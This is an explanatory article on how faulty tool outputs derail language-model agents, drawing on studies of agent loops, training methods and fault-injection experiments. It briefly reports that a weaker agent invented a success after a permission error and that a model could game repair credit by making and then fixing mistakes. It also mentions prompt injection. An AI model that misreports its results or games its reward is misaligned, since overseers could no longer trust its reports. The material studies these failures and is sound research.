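# Wrong tool outputs as distractors: how faulty tool feedback derails language-model agents

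## How a wrong tool output can pull an agent off its task

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads what they return until it gives an answer or reaches a limit. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a code interpreter, a search engine, a customer database or a flight-booking service. They supply things that text generation alone can't, like exact arithmetic or today's prices, but the agent then depends on outputs that are sometimes wrong. A service may time out, a database may hold old values, or a program may compute the wrong thing because the model wrote it badly. Occasionally, a web page contains text that somebody planted to mislead agents.

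A wrong tool output can make an agent fail its task in two ways. The agent may accept the output as true and build on it, or it may notice a problem and use its remaining steps to rerun, test and reinstall the tool instead of answering the user's question. More checking helps prevent the first failure but makes the second more likely, so it can't be the whole remedy.

Suppose a user asks an agent how many prime numbers lie below 1,000. The correct answer is 168, and suppose the model would have given it without any tool, since the figure is common in mathematical texts. The agent instead writes and runs a short Python program, which prints 167 with no error message. The agent now has two conflicting answers.

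### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model a prompt with the user's request, instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

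The pattern goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who had a model alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations, and choose each action from a context that held everything so far. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a study of e-commerce agents, put the loop in mathematical form. At step $t$ the agent picks an action $a_t$ on the basis of the user's query, the available tools and the history so far, $H_t$. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the action and the observation both go onto the end of the history:

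$$H_{t+1} = (H_t, a_t, o_t)$$

This update adds $o_t$ to the history whether or not $o_t$ is correct, and every later action depends on that history. The printed 167 is part of the model's input at step 2 and is still there at step 40 unless something removes it.

Engineers have a reason to leave a wrong output in the prompt. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the server can reuse computation from the previous request. Editing an early output would prevent that reuse. However, Anthropic's *Context editing*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, describes an optional feature that clears the oldest tool results once the prompt passes a threshold (by default 100,000 input tokens, where a token is a word or part of one). It keeps the three most recent results and replaces each older one with placeholder text. OpenAI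 and Anthropic also offer compaction, which replaces a long history with something shorter, such as a summary.

Neither clearing tool outputs nor summarizing separates right outputs from wrong ones. If the agent wrote "there are 167 primes" in its own text before the printed output was cleared, that sentence remains. A summary may well keep the figure as a finding but omit the program that produced it.

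Some evidence also suggests that an error in the context can harm a model's later reasoning, beyond passing on a wrong value. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models reasoning problems along with one or two failed solution drafts, and told the models to verify the drafts first. Performance typically dropped by 10–20% compared with solving the problems without a draft. It still dropped substantially when the models were told that the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle, new solutions were structurally closer to the failed draft than solutions written without seeing it. The size of the effect varied a lot. On ten hard competition problems, one failed draft lowered the score of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 went from 89% to 88%.

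Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect with a much simpler task. Their models kept a running sum over many turns, and the researchers planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models made a new mistake at turn 100, not counting the wrong total they had inherited. Deleting the earlier history helped. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, which is a little hard to reconcile with the study by Cheng and colleagues, who also tested reasoning models.

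A likely explanation is that the reasoning models in the running-sum task never referred back to their old answers, whereas the models given drafts were told to read them. An agent that needs a tool's output is more like a model told to read a draft. Both studies planted errors in solutions and answers, not in tool outputs, so they make it plausible, but don't show, that a stray 167 from a tool biases later steps.

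### Kinds of wrong output

Winston and Just (2025) observed in *A Taxonomy of Failures in Tool-Augmented LLMs* that most research on tool-using models has tried to make them more capable and accurate, and much less has focused on describing how they fail. To decide what an agent should do next, it helps to know where the error came from, whether anything signals it, and whether it will go away.

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) trace a wrong output to the tool's input, to missing context, or to the tool itself. In the primes example, the most common cause is the input. If the program's loop starts at 3, it skips the prime number 2 and counts one too few, even though the interpreter runs the program exactly as written. Missing context matters more for robots, whose planning software can't account for what is inside a closed cupboard.

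A tool can also be at fault when nothing is broken in the usual sense. Zhang and colleagues describe a user-profile tool that returned "local sports" for someone who watches local football videos. After an update, it returned "blockchain" instead, because it gave too much weight to one video's mention of blockchain-based fan tokens. The developers had built their agent around the tool's old behaviour.

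Wrong outputs can also come from an attacker, who, unlike other sources, can shape them to pass the agent's checks. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), a workbench for replaying an agent's run with one tool response altered, therefore groups security faults separately from tool-execution and data-quality faults. The security faults include prompt injection, which is text placed in content an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions.

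Faults also differ in how easily an agent can detect them. An explicit fault produces an error message or a timeout, while a silent fault is a well-formed output with wrong content. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls these "loud" and "quiet". Some silent faults are detectable because the value is impossible, like a negative number of items in stock. Others can't be detected with the information the agent has. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their tests because an agent needs dated evidence to recognise a value as stale, and it doesn't have that evidence. The 167 falls somewhere between, since it looks fine alone and the agent can detect the error only by comparison.

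A fault is transient if it goes away on a retry and permanent if it does not. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines this property, persistence, with visibility to define four classes of fault for its benchmark, ToolMaze. Its explicit transient faults include the web status codes 503 (service temporarily unavailable) and 429 (too many requests), and its explicit permanent faults include 404 (not found) and 410 (permanently removed). An agent should retry after a transient fault. After a permanent one, it should find another route to the goal or, if none exists, stop and report the failure. A bug in the agent's own program doesn't fit neatly into either class, because it recurs on every identical rerun but goes away once the program is edited.

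| What happens in the primes task | Source | Visibility | Persistence | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop starts at 3 and the program prints 167 | Agent's own call | Silent | Until the agent edits the code | Try a second method, fix the loop |
| A missing bracket produces a syntax error | Agent's own call | Explicit | Until the agent edits the code | Correct the line |
| The interpreter times out under heavy load | Tool | Explicit | Usually transient | Retry |
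| The operator has withdrawn the interpreter | Tool | Explicit | Permanent | Work without it, or stop and report |
| The interpreter returns the stored output of an older script | Tool | Silent | Either | Compare with a second method |
| A web page with a planted figure gives 167 | Attacker | Silent | Permanent | Compare with an independent source |

### When an error matters

Not every wrong output deserves a response. Sun and colleagues define a task-critical error with a threshold. Let $o$ be the tool's actual output, $o^*$ the correct one, $d$ a distance between them, $\hat{y}$ the agent's final result and $s_{\text{task}}$ the score of that result. Then an error is critical when the distance exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$ beyond which the score falls:

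$$d(o, o^*) > \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o) < s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o^*)$$

Below the threshold, they argue, the agent can ignore the mistake. They give the example of a household robot whose object detector mistakes a tomato for an apple. If the robot needs the tomato, this error makes the task fail, while misidentifying the bread matters much less.

For the primes, the distance is 1 because the user wants an exact count, so any deviation is critical. If the user had asked whether more than 150 primes lie below 1,000, the output of 167 would be harmless, since even a count 17 too low would give the right answer. An agent that looked for the missing prime would then be fixing an error that can't affect its answer. The threshold therefore depends on the task, and the same output from the same interpreter can be a serious error or a trivial one.

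The definition measures only how wrong the content is, and the advice that goes with it assumes that the agent leaves harmless errors alone. But Sun and colleagues themselves found that models often rejected outputs whose errors made no difference to the task. Kraishan's agents reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without an injected fault, though some of those runs contained real errors from the test environment. So an output below the threshold, or even a correct one, can still lead an agent to fail its task by drawing effort away from it.

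### Three ways to go on from 167

In the first continuation, the agent makes one call, accepts the output, and answers 167, which is wrong. If a later step uses the count, for example to calculate the average gap between primes, that result is wrong too.

In the second, the agent compares 167 with the 168 it would have given without the tool, and writes another short program that uses a different method, such as crossing out the multiples of each prime in turn. This program prints 168. The agent may also print the start of the first program's list, see that it begins 3, 5, 7, and realize that 2 is missing. It answers 168 after two or three calls.

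In the third case, the agent investigates the interpreter. It runs the unchanged program again and gets 167. It then looks up the Python version, tests whether division works, reinstalls a library, and writes tests for its own checks. Each step looks defensible on its own, but the run either reaches the step limit with no answer or ends with 168 after thirty calls.

Sun and colleagues divide the handling of a tool error into detecting it, working out which part is at fault, and choosing a recovery, such as refining the input or replacing the tool. The agent that accepts 167 fails at detection. The agent that takes the interpreter apart detects the error but blames the tool, when its own loop is far more likely to be at fault. If that run ends without an answer, both agents score zero on a plain success rate. Kraishan therefore records separately whether an agent noticed the problem, whether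 its next action differed from the failed one, whether it recovered, and whether it called the same tool three or more times in a row.

This kind of error is harder to detect than it may seem. Sun and colleagues point out that people catch tool errors with rough expectations, such as that the product of 120 and 131 should be around 10,000 and end in a zero. The equivalent for counting the primes up to $n$ is the estimate $n/\ln n$, which gives about 145 for $n = 1{,}000$. With that estimate, an agent could reject an output of 1,670 but couldn't tell whether 167 or 168 is correct, so it needs to recall the exact figure or run a second computation.

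### How much debugging is reasonable

Some simple arithmetic shows where suspicion should fall. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that before the run there is a 5% chance that the agent's expectation of 168 is wrong, a 10% chance that its code has a bug, and a 0.1% chance that the interpreter is faulty. Suppose also that any one of these produces a mismatch and that two of them never coincide. The chances add up to 15.1%, and once a mismatch has occurred, each explanation gets its share of that total:

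- wrong expectation: 5 / 15.1, or about 33%
- bug in the code: 10 / 15.1, or about 66%
- faulty interpreter: 0.1 / 15.1, or about 0.7%

The mismatch is a strong reason to check the code and a decent reason to doubt the remembered figure. It also makes a faulty interpreter nearly seven times more likely than before, which may be partly why investigating it is tempting, but the probability is still under one in a hundred.

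How the agent checks matters as much as what it suspects. Rerunning the same program is almost useless, because it would print 167 again whether the code has a bug or the expectation is wrong. A second program that uses a different method can distinguish the two cases. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of a bug, and that a buggy version prints exactly 168 one time in ten. If it prints 168, that one extra call raises the probability that 168 is the right answer from about 67% to over 99%.

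These conclusions depend on the starting probabilities. If interpreters failed in 10% of runs, the same mismatch would have a 20% chance of being due to a wrong expectation and a 40% chance of being due to each of the other two explanations, so it would be sensible to test the interpreter early. In experiments that inject a fault into most runs, tools are much less reliable than usual, and the amount of suspicion that helps an agent there would be excessive in ordinary use.

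Retrying follows a similar logic. Suppose that the interpreter times out, that 80% of such faults are transient, and that each retry clears a transient fault 90% of the time (again, invented figures). The first retry then works 72% of the time. If it fails, the chance that the fault is permanent rises from 20% to about 71%. After a second failure it is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 96\%$$

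and a third retry would work only about 3.5% of the time. One retry is clearly worth making, a second is defensible at about 26%, and after that the agent should look for another way.

The calculation treats retries as independent, but real ones often aren't. Two attempts within a second of each other can both hit the same one-minute outage, so a short wait may help more than another immediate attempt. An explicit error code can also change the initial odds that a retry will work. A 410 means the tool is gone, so even the first retry is nearly pointless. When the fault is silent, a retry may fetch the same wrong value. Mazumder and Lia found that, for the weakest agent they tested, automatic retries repaired timeouts but did almost nothing for stale data.

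### Where debugging becomes a detour

Debugging serves the task only as long as some plausible result of the next check would change the agent's answer or its next useful action, and that change would justify the call. After that, even competent debugging distracts the agent from its task.

Once the second method has printed 168, the agent may still not know why the first program printed 167. The answer is 168 under almost every explanation, so the agent should give it without looking for the cause. Finding the cause becomes worthwhile if the agent will use the same code again. If it must next add up the primes, for example, the same bug would leave 2 out of the sum, so it should take a minute to fix the loop. And if the user had asked why the program prints 167, the agent would need to debug it to answer.

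When a fault is permanent, the most useful thing an agent can do is sometimes to report failure. Mazumder and Lia describe an agent that met an injected 403 error (permission denied) and investigated over several steps before reporting it. A weaker agent invented a success. Their criterion for this fault is that the agent report the refusal and attempt no workaround, so some of the first agent's steps were probably unnecessary, but they did far less harm than inventing a success would have.

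Zhu and colleagues measure wasted calls with a metric they call recovery cost. For a run that succeeds, it is $1 - c^*/c$, where $c$ is the number of tool calls from the first faulty response to the end and $c^*$ is the smallest number that would have been enough. A run that fails gets a recovery cost of 1. If two calls were enough for the primes, the agent that made two calls gets a score of 0 and the agent that made thirty gets about 0.93.

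The measure is useful for comparing agents, but whoever sets $c^*$ already knows what the fault is. The agent doesn't, and some of its extra calls give it information it needs. A high value alone therefore doesn't show that the agent took a detour. To show that, one has to go through the run and check whether the agent could still have learned something from each call that mattered for the answer. A first retry after a timeout passes this test, as does trying a second method after a mismatch, but a fifth identical rerun of the primes program does not.

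## Code execution errors: evidence from training runs

The primes example, in which an agent took the interpreter apart, was invented, but researchers who train models to use Python see milder versions of the same behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the model makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the model can run code during its attempts, researchers can track how often the code fails, what the model does next, and whether more training stops the behaviour.

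*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such training at Microsoft Research. The main model has 14 billion parameters and solves competition maths problems over several turns. In each turn it reasons and may write a program. The environment then returns the program's output, a note that there was none, an error message, or a timeout. The researchers observed that error messages have nothing to do with the maths problem and that the model spends tokens repairing its code when it could be reasoning, a distraction that a model without tools doesn't face.

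They didn't measure how many tokens went into repairs, and not every repair is a detour. In one of their published runs, a program crashes while testing whether a remainder is zero. The model drops the faulty test, prints the remainders instead, and answers correctly one call later. In another, the model counts 24 valid colourings of a grid and then considers running the code again "to ensure it wasn't a one-time anomaly", a check that is close to worthless, like a rerun of the primes program.

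These errors come mostly from the model's own bad code, not from a faulty interpreter. A timeout looks the same to the model whether its program loops forever or the machine is slow, but overload was probably rare because Shang and colleagues built a separate service that can run 45,000 programs per training step and returns each result in 0.3 seconds on average. The error messages were therefore usually true and often useful. Training runs like theirs can show how a model copes with its own bugs, but they provide little evidence of how it would cope with an interpreter that returned wrong results.

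### Why rewarding only the final answer leaves errors in place

Shang and colleagues start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. Each run $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares the run with the other runs on the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This number, called the advantage, applies to every token the model wrote in the run. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

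Suppose 10 of 16 runs are right. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right run gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong run about −1.29. If one of the right runs crashed twice before its third program worked, the two crashed programs get the same +0.77 as the working one, and the update makes all three more likely.

Under plain GRPO, the share of tool calls that failed in correctly answered runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B, two open models from Alibaba. If failures were independent, a correct run with four calls would contain at least one failure 48% of the time at a 15% failure rate and 34% of the time at a 10% rate.

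Why did the rate fall at all, when the reward ignores errors? A likely reason is that errors cost the model correct answers early in training. In the example above, suppose that only 40% of runs with a crash end correctly. The average advantage of a crashed program is then

$$0.4 \times 0.77 - 0.6 \times 1.29 \approx -0.47$$

and training discourages it. Once the model repairs its code so well that runs with a crash succeed as often as the rest, 62.5% of the time, the average is zero. Training then has no reason to remove the remaining errors, however many tokens they waste. Shang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits both the fall and the plateau.

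The same rule also has the opposite fault, because a program that works perfectly gets a negative advantage if the run later goes wrong. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), researchers in Hong Kong, Beijing and Shanghai studied this in a multi-turn version of GRPO that averages rewards over turns. They added up the credit that training gives to all the tokens in tool calls for one problem:

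$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^+ - \bar m^-\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of turns, $N$ the number of tokens, $\sigma$ the spread of the rewards, and $\bar m^+$ and $\bar m^-$ the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in right and wrong runs. If wrong runs average more tool-call tokens per turn than right runs, the total is negative even when most runs are right.

After a failed call, the models were more likely to call a tool again in the next turn, and runs whose first call failed tended to be longer. In all four models tested, runs that ended in a wrong answer contained more retries than those that ended in a correct one. This is about the strongest evidence in the training studies that detours are associated with failure, though hard problems could cause both the crashes and the wrong answers.

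In one of these training runs, with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B, the share of calls that executed successfully fell while the model kept using the tool about as often. Its accuracy peaked and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. Shang and colleagues saw the error rate fall, but they counted errors only in correct runs and used larger models, so the two results may not conflict. The researchers who trained the Qwen model then kept the total credit for tool calls from going negative and made two other changes to the training. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 39.9% to 43.5%, and from 28.6% to 33.2% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, leaving out only the credit correction removed about three points of that gain.

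One remedy is to score the steps as well as the answer. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) argues for this because a reward at the end can't single out the first step from which a run could no longer recover. Shang and colleagues decided against step rewards and penalties for failed calls. They worried that penalties would discourage a weak model from experimenting, and that a model might learn to score well on the steps without solving more problems. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) points out that if a repair earns credit even when the model caused the error, the model could earn extra credit by making a mistake and then fixing it. The paper's method therefore limits the credit for a repair to a budget set by the penalty for the original error.

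### Learning from the cleaner successes

GRPO-RoC, the remedy in rStar2-Agent, leaves the reward alone and changes which runs the model learns from. RoC stands for "resample on correct". For each problem, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model produces 32 runs, twice as many as the update will use, and a checker marks each final answer right or wrong.
2. Half of the wrong runs stay in, chosen at random, so that the model still learns from many kinds of failure.
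3. Each right run gets a penalty for failed tool calls and for bad formatting.
4. Half of the right runs stay in, and runs with lower penalties have a better chance.
5. The 16 remaining runs go into the ordinary GRPO update.

The penalty in step 3 is the sum of two parts. The first is the tool-error ratio:

$$p_{\text{err}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if the run has no tool calls} \\ \dfrac{\text{failed tool calls}}{\text{all tool calls}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

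The second concerns the tags that mark the final answer. A run should contain exactly one answer block, and models sometimes go on reasoning after it and then answer again:

$$p_{\text{format}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if there is no answer block} \\ \min\left(1, \dfrac{\text{answer blocks} - 1}{\text{turns}}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The chance of selection is inversely proportional to $p_{\text{total}} = p_{\text{err}} + p_{\text{format}}$. Take two right runs, A and B, and for comparison a third, C, that never used the tool:

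| Run | Calls (failed) | Turns | Answer blocks | $p_{\text{err}}$ | $p_{\text{format}}$ | $p_{\text{total}}$ | Weight $1/p_{\text{total}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (1) | 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| B | 4 (2) | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In a single draw, A is 3.5 times as likely as B to stay in. C does worse than A although nothing went wrong in it, because the default of 0.5 is there to encourage tool use. (Taken literally, the rule gives a flawless run an infinite weight, so any implementation needs a small constant or some special treatment for such runs.)

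Halving both groups leaves the success rate unchanged. If 20 of the 32 runs are right, 10 right and 6 wrong runs remain, so the advantages are still +0.77 for right runs and −1.29 for wrong ones. GRPO-RoC makes failed calls rarer in the successful runs that the model learns to imitate, without penalizing the calls themselves.

The error ratio also misses failures that the environment can't detect. The program that printed 167 in the primes example ran without an error, so it would count as a successful call. This kind of training could make a model's code crash less often without making the model better at noticing silent faults.

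With GRPO-RoC, the share of failed calls in correct runs kept falling, whereas with plain GRPO it had levelled off. To see whether this improved maths performance, Shang and colleagues trained a second model for 300 steps with the same settings but without the resampling, using all 16 runs. They tested both models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American maths competition. The GRPO-RoC model was more accurate on both throughout training, and its responses were considerably shorter on average. They published this comparison only as curves, but they report separately that the main model scored 72.1% on AIME 2024 and 64.2% on AIME 2025 after its first 300 steps of GRPO-RoC training, with training responses of about 4,000 tokens.

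We would expect shorter responses and higher accuracy if the model had been wasting tokens on repairs, but the resampling changes more than the number of errors. It also draws on twice as many runs, favours tidy formatting, and disfavours runs without tools. Runs with few crashes may also have been better for other reasons, such as the model understanding the problem sooner. Generating 32 runs and keeping a random half of each group would have separated some of these effects, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

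The finished model scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 with an average of 9,340 tokens per response. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, trained from the same base model, scored 79.3% with an average of 14,748. This comparison is even less controlled, because Shang and colleagues also capped responses at 8,000 and later 12,000 tokens during training, which would by itself encourage shorter responses.

An attempt to filter out repetition also failed. A simple detector for repeated strings of words lowered the scores because it flagged runs in which the model checked a result by making two similar calls with different inputs. As text, such a check can look almost the same as the start of a loop.

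### Removing failed calls from the record

Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, object that GRPO-RoC throws away half of the runs it produces, even though producing runs takes up most of the computing time in this kind of training. They edit the runs instead. When a program fails, the model sees the error message and gets up to three attempts to correct it. If one works, CLEANER replaces the failed program with the working one, so that the run used for training looks as if the model had got it right the first time.

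CLEANER decides how much to replace by scoring how similar the text of the failed and working programs is, from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the error was probably minor, such as a typo, so CLEANER keeps the original reasoning and replaces only the code. If the score is lower, the model has probably changed its approach, so CLEANER also replaces the original reasoning with the reasoning written after the error. It then recalculates the working program's probability in the edited context, because the model originally wrote that program with the error message in its context.

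The main comparison uses a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, and a control with the same training but no editing. The editing can also run at test time, where it hides the model's failed calls from it as it works. The headline scores include that help, but Xu and colleagues also tested the model without it:

| Benchmark | Control | CLEANER, editing on at test time | CLEANER, editing off at test time |
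|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 59.4% | 67.1% | 64.6% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 56.9% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 26.6% | 26.8% | 26.6% |

The model kept most of the gain once the editing was off, which suggests that it had learned to write better code or to reason better. However, part of the gain on AIME 2025 may come from the choice of training settings. With half the learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the model), the control reached 63.3% and CLEANER 64.2%. On AIME 2024, the gap was still about four points at the lower rate. Each AIME edition has only 30 problems, so a one-point difference doesn't mean much.

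Xu and colleagues also paired each failed program with its correction and trained the model directly to prefer the correction. The model became slightly better at repairing snippets of code, but it solved no more problems overall, and its performance collapsed late in training. They think the failures often began in the reasoning before the code, so penalising only the code did not address the cause. This gives some support to Shang and colleagues' worry about penalties, though it is one attempt with one kind of penalty.

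A model trained only on error-free runs might also lose the ability to recover from errors. Xu and colleagues therefore left 30% of the runs unedited for their 7-billion-parameter model, to preserve its ability to debug. They didn't test either model with a faulty interpreter. Training with deliberately injected faults, which a later section covers, instead gives the model more failures to learn from.

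### Tool output as unfamiliar text

Both of these remedies assume that errors make tool use hard to learn. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, trace part of the difficulty to a more general problem, that tool output doesn't read like text the model would write itself. In one run they examined, the model gave extremely low probabilities to some tokens in the interpreter's output. Its own writing then included more and more improbable tokens in turns 2 and 3, and was nonsense by turn 4.

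Improbable tokens can also damage the model during training. The size of the update from a token $c$ is proportional to, among other things,

$$\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability the model gave to that token and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the model gives 0.9 to one token and 0.1 to another, the expression is about 0.14 when it writes the likely token and 1.27 when it writes the unlikely one. The unlikely token therefore pulls nine times as hard on the model. In runs with a negative advantage, a second factor can grow without limit, and the training becomes unstable.

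Xue and colleagues look for an easily detected symptom, the void turn, in which the model produces neither a complete program nor a final answer, for example because it stopped in the middle of its code. Their method, SimpleTIR, excludes every run with a void turn from the training update. With this filter, training from the base model Qwen2.5-7B reached 50.5% on AIME 2024, compared with at most 20.8% for multi-turn training without it. Training without any tool reached 22.1%, so the interpreter brought no benefit until training was stable. Stopping runs at the void turn but still learning from them reached only 26.1%.

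This effect is much larger than in the other studies, but it may depend on the starting model. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, SimpleTIR averaged 27.5% and 39.7% with two small instruction-tuned models, slightly below the 28.6% and 39.9% of ordinary multi-turn GRPO.

SimpleTIR also doesn't isolate the effect of wrong outputs. A correct table of numbers may be as unfamiliar to a model as an error message, and a void turn can follow either. The results do suggest that tool output disrupts small models that haven't yet trained with it. When Xue and colleagues merely gave Qwen2.5-7B access to the interpreter, its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 51.9% to 18.0%. Some of that drop probably came from trouble with the format of tool calls.

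The studies also differ on how to interpret repairs in correct runs. Xue and colleagues found error correction in 38.0% of their 32-billion-parameter model's correct responses, compared with 25.8% for an earlier system called ReTool, and they consider this a strength. Shang and colleagues treat the failed calls that make such corrections necessary as waste. Both can be right, since it is useful for an agent to be able to fix its code but better if it seldom has to. A count of repairs alone therefore doesn't show whether a model recovers well from errors or just makes many of them.

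### Do errors in the context cause more errors?

If an error in the context makes the next error more likely, even an otherwise harmless crash does more than use up tokens on a fix. The training results can't show whether errors have this effect, because each method also changes which runs the model learns from. Sinha and colleagues tested for it without training, in the running-sum experiment mentioned in the previous section.

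Each model had a dictionary that assigned every word a number between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but the chance that Qwen3-32B had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would take $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$ turns to fall to 50%.

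Accuracy per turn also declined as the task went on, which might have been due to the growing context or to the mistakes in it. The researchers used the planted errors to separate the two. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were still almost perfect at turn 100, but planted errors lowered even their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the way that fits it best, and more mistakes fit a text full of mistakes.

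The reasoning models that avoided the effect, all Qwen3 models, did so even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, which may have helped. Telling models to recheck the total at each turn was less effective. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first but filled up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

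The task is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (text-based household tasks). These estimates are rough, because an agent that doesn't know how to search a shop will fail repeatedly even if it can't see its earlier failures.

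Some evidence on failed tool calls comes from very small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) summarises a study by Gumaan in which a record of a failed call raised the probability that the model would repeat the call from 0.06 to 0.54. A description of the failure, supplied by the harness, removed 76% of this effect. But models repeated the failed call most often when they retried from a clean context, with the failed attempt deleted. A record of a failed call apparently gives the model both something to copy and information about what not to try again.

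Deleting or rewriting errors can therefore backfire, particularly when a call has changed something outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points where the agent had just saved a wrong value. The researchers edited the history, let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue, and measured the share of the next few values that ended up correct. That share was 66% with a truthful note about the mistake and 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. It fell from 50% to 44% when they rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have saved the correct value, although the wrong one was still stored.

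This rewriting resembles CLEANER's in that both replace a failed step with a successful one, but CLEANER's corrected program has actually run, and a crashed maths script usually has no lasting effects. By contrast, a booking tool that fails halfway may already have reserved a seat, and an agent whose record omits the failure has no reason to check.

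## Do agents notice a wrong output? Experiments with a single injected fault

Training runs provide little evidence on whether an agent notices a wrong output, so researchers test this directly by replacing a correct tool output with a wrong one and observing what the model does next. Because they know what the tool should have returned, they can distinguish a model that didn't notice the error from one that noticed it but couldn't work around it.

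### The faulty calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2024. They generated 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and put each in a prompt with a calculator's output. In the faulty condition, the output had a wrong digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign, so 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. The prompt contained no warning that the calculator could fail.

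| Model | Best accuracy without a calculator | With a correct calculator | With a faulty calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

Every model did worse with the faulty calculator than with none, and the models tended to copy the wrong figure. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the best scores without a calculator came from prompts with worked examples. When Sun and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning and worked examples to the faulty-calculator prompt, GPT-3.5's score rose to 87%, but Command-R's fell to 11%.

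They then gave the models the easier job of accepting or rejecting 300 wrong outputs and 300 correct ones. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of the 600 correctly, so it must have rejected at least 58% of the wrong ones, even if it accepted every correct one. Yet it had solved only 23% of the problems when it had to give an answer itself. Recognising a wrong output and overriding it are therefore separate abilities, even in a task this simple.

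The models relied on different cues. GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 caught flipped signs more often than other kinds of error, while GPT-3.5 and Command-R caught wrong magnitudes most often and Command-R+ caught wrong last digits most often. The number of characters that differed from the correct answer predicted rejection better than the numerical size of the error. All the models rejected far fewer wrong outputs when the correct answer exceeded a million. They caught errors more often in problems they could solve unaided, but the larger models also caught most errors in problems they couldn't solve.

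The second experiment used ALFRED, a simulator of household tasks, and its errors came from real software. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 Pro saw the robot's camera image and had to accept or reject the output of either an object detector or a planner that proposed the next action. With no hints and no step-by-step reasoning, their F1 scores, which penalize both missed errors and false alarms, were between 43 and 68 out of 100. With the best prompts, the scores were between 60 and 69. Many of the mistakes were false alarms, and the models did very badly on detector outputs that contained no error.

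### When the model makes the call itself

In the calculator experiment, the prompt already contained the tool's output. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models that call their tools themselves. One of the tools was a Python interpreter, and the task was to evaluate an arithmetic expression. The harness multiplied or divided every number in the printed output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

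On average, the models passed on the wrong result in 35.5% of runs, ranging from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. The average was still 33.5% on problems that the models had solved without a tool, so the failure wasn't limited to problems where they needed the interpreter.

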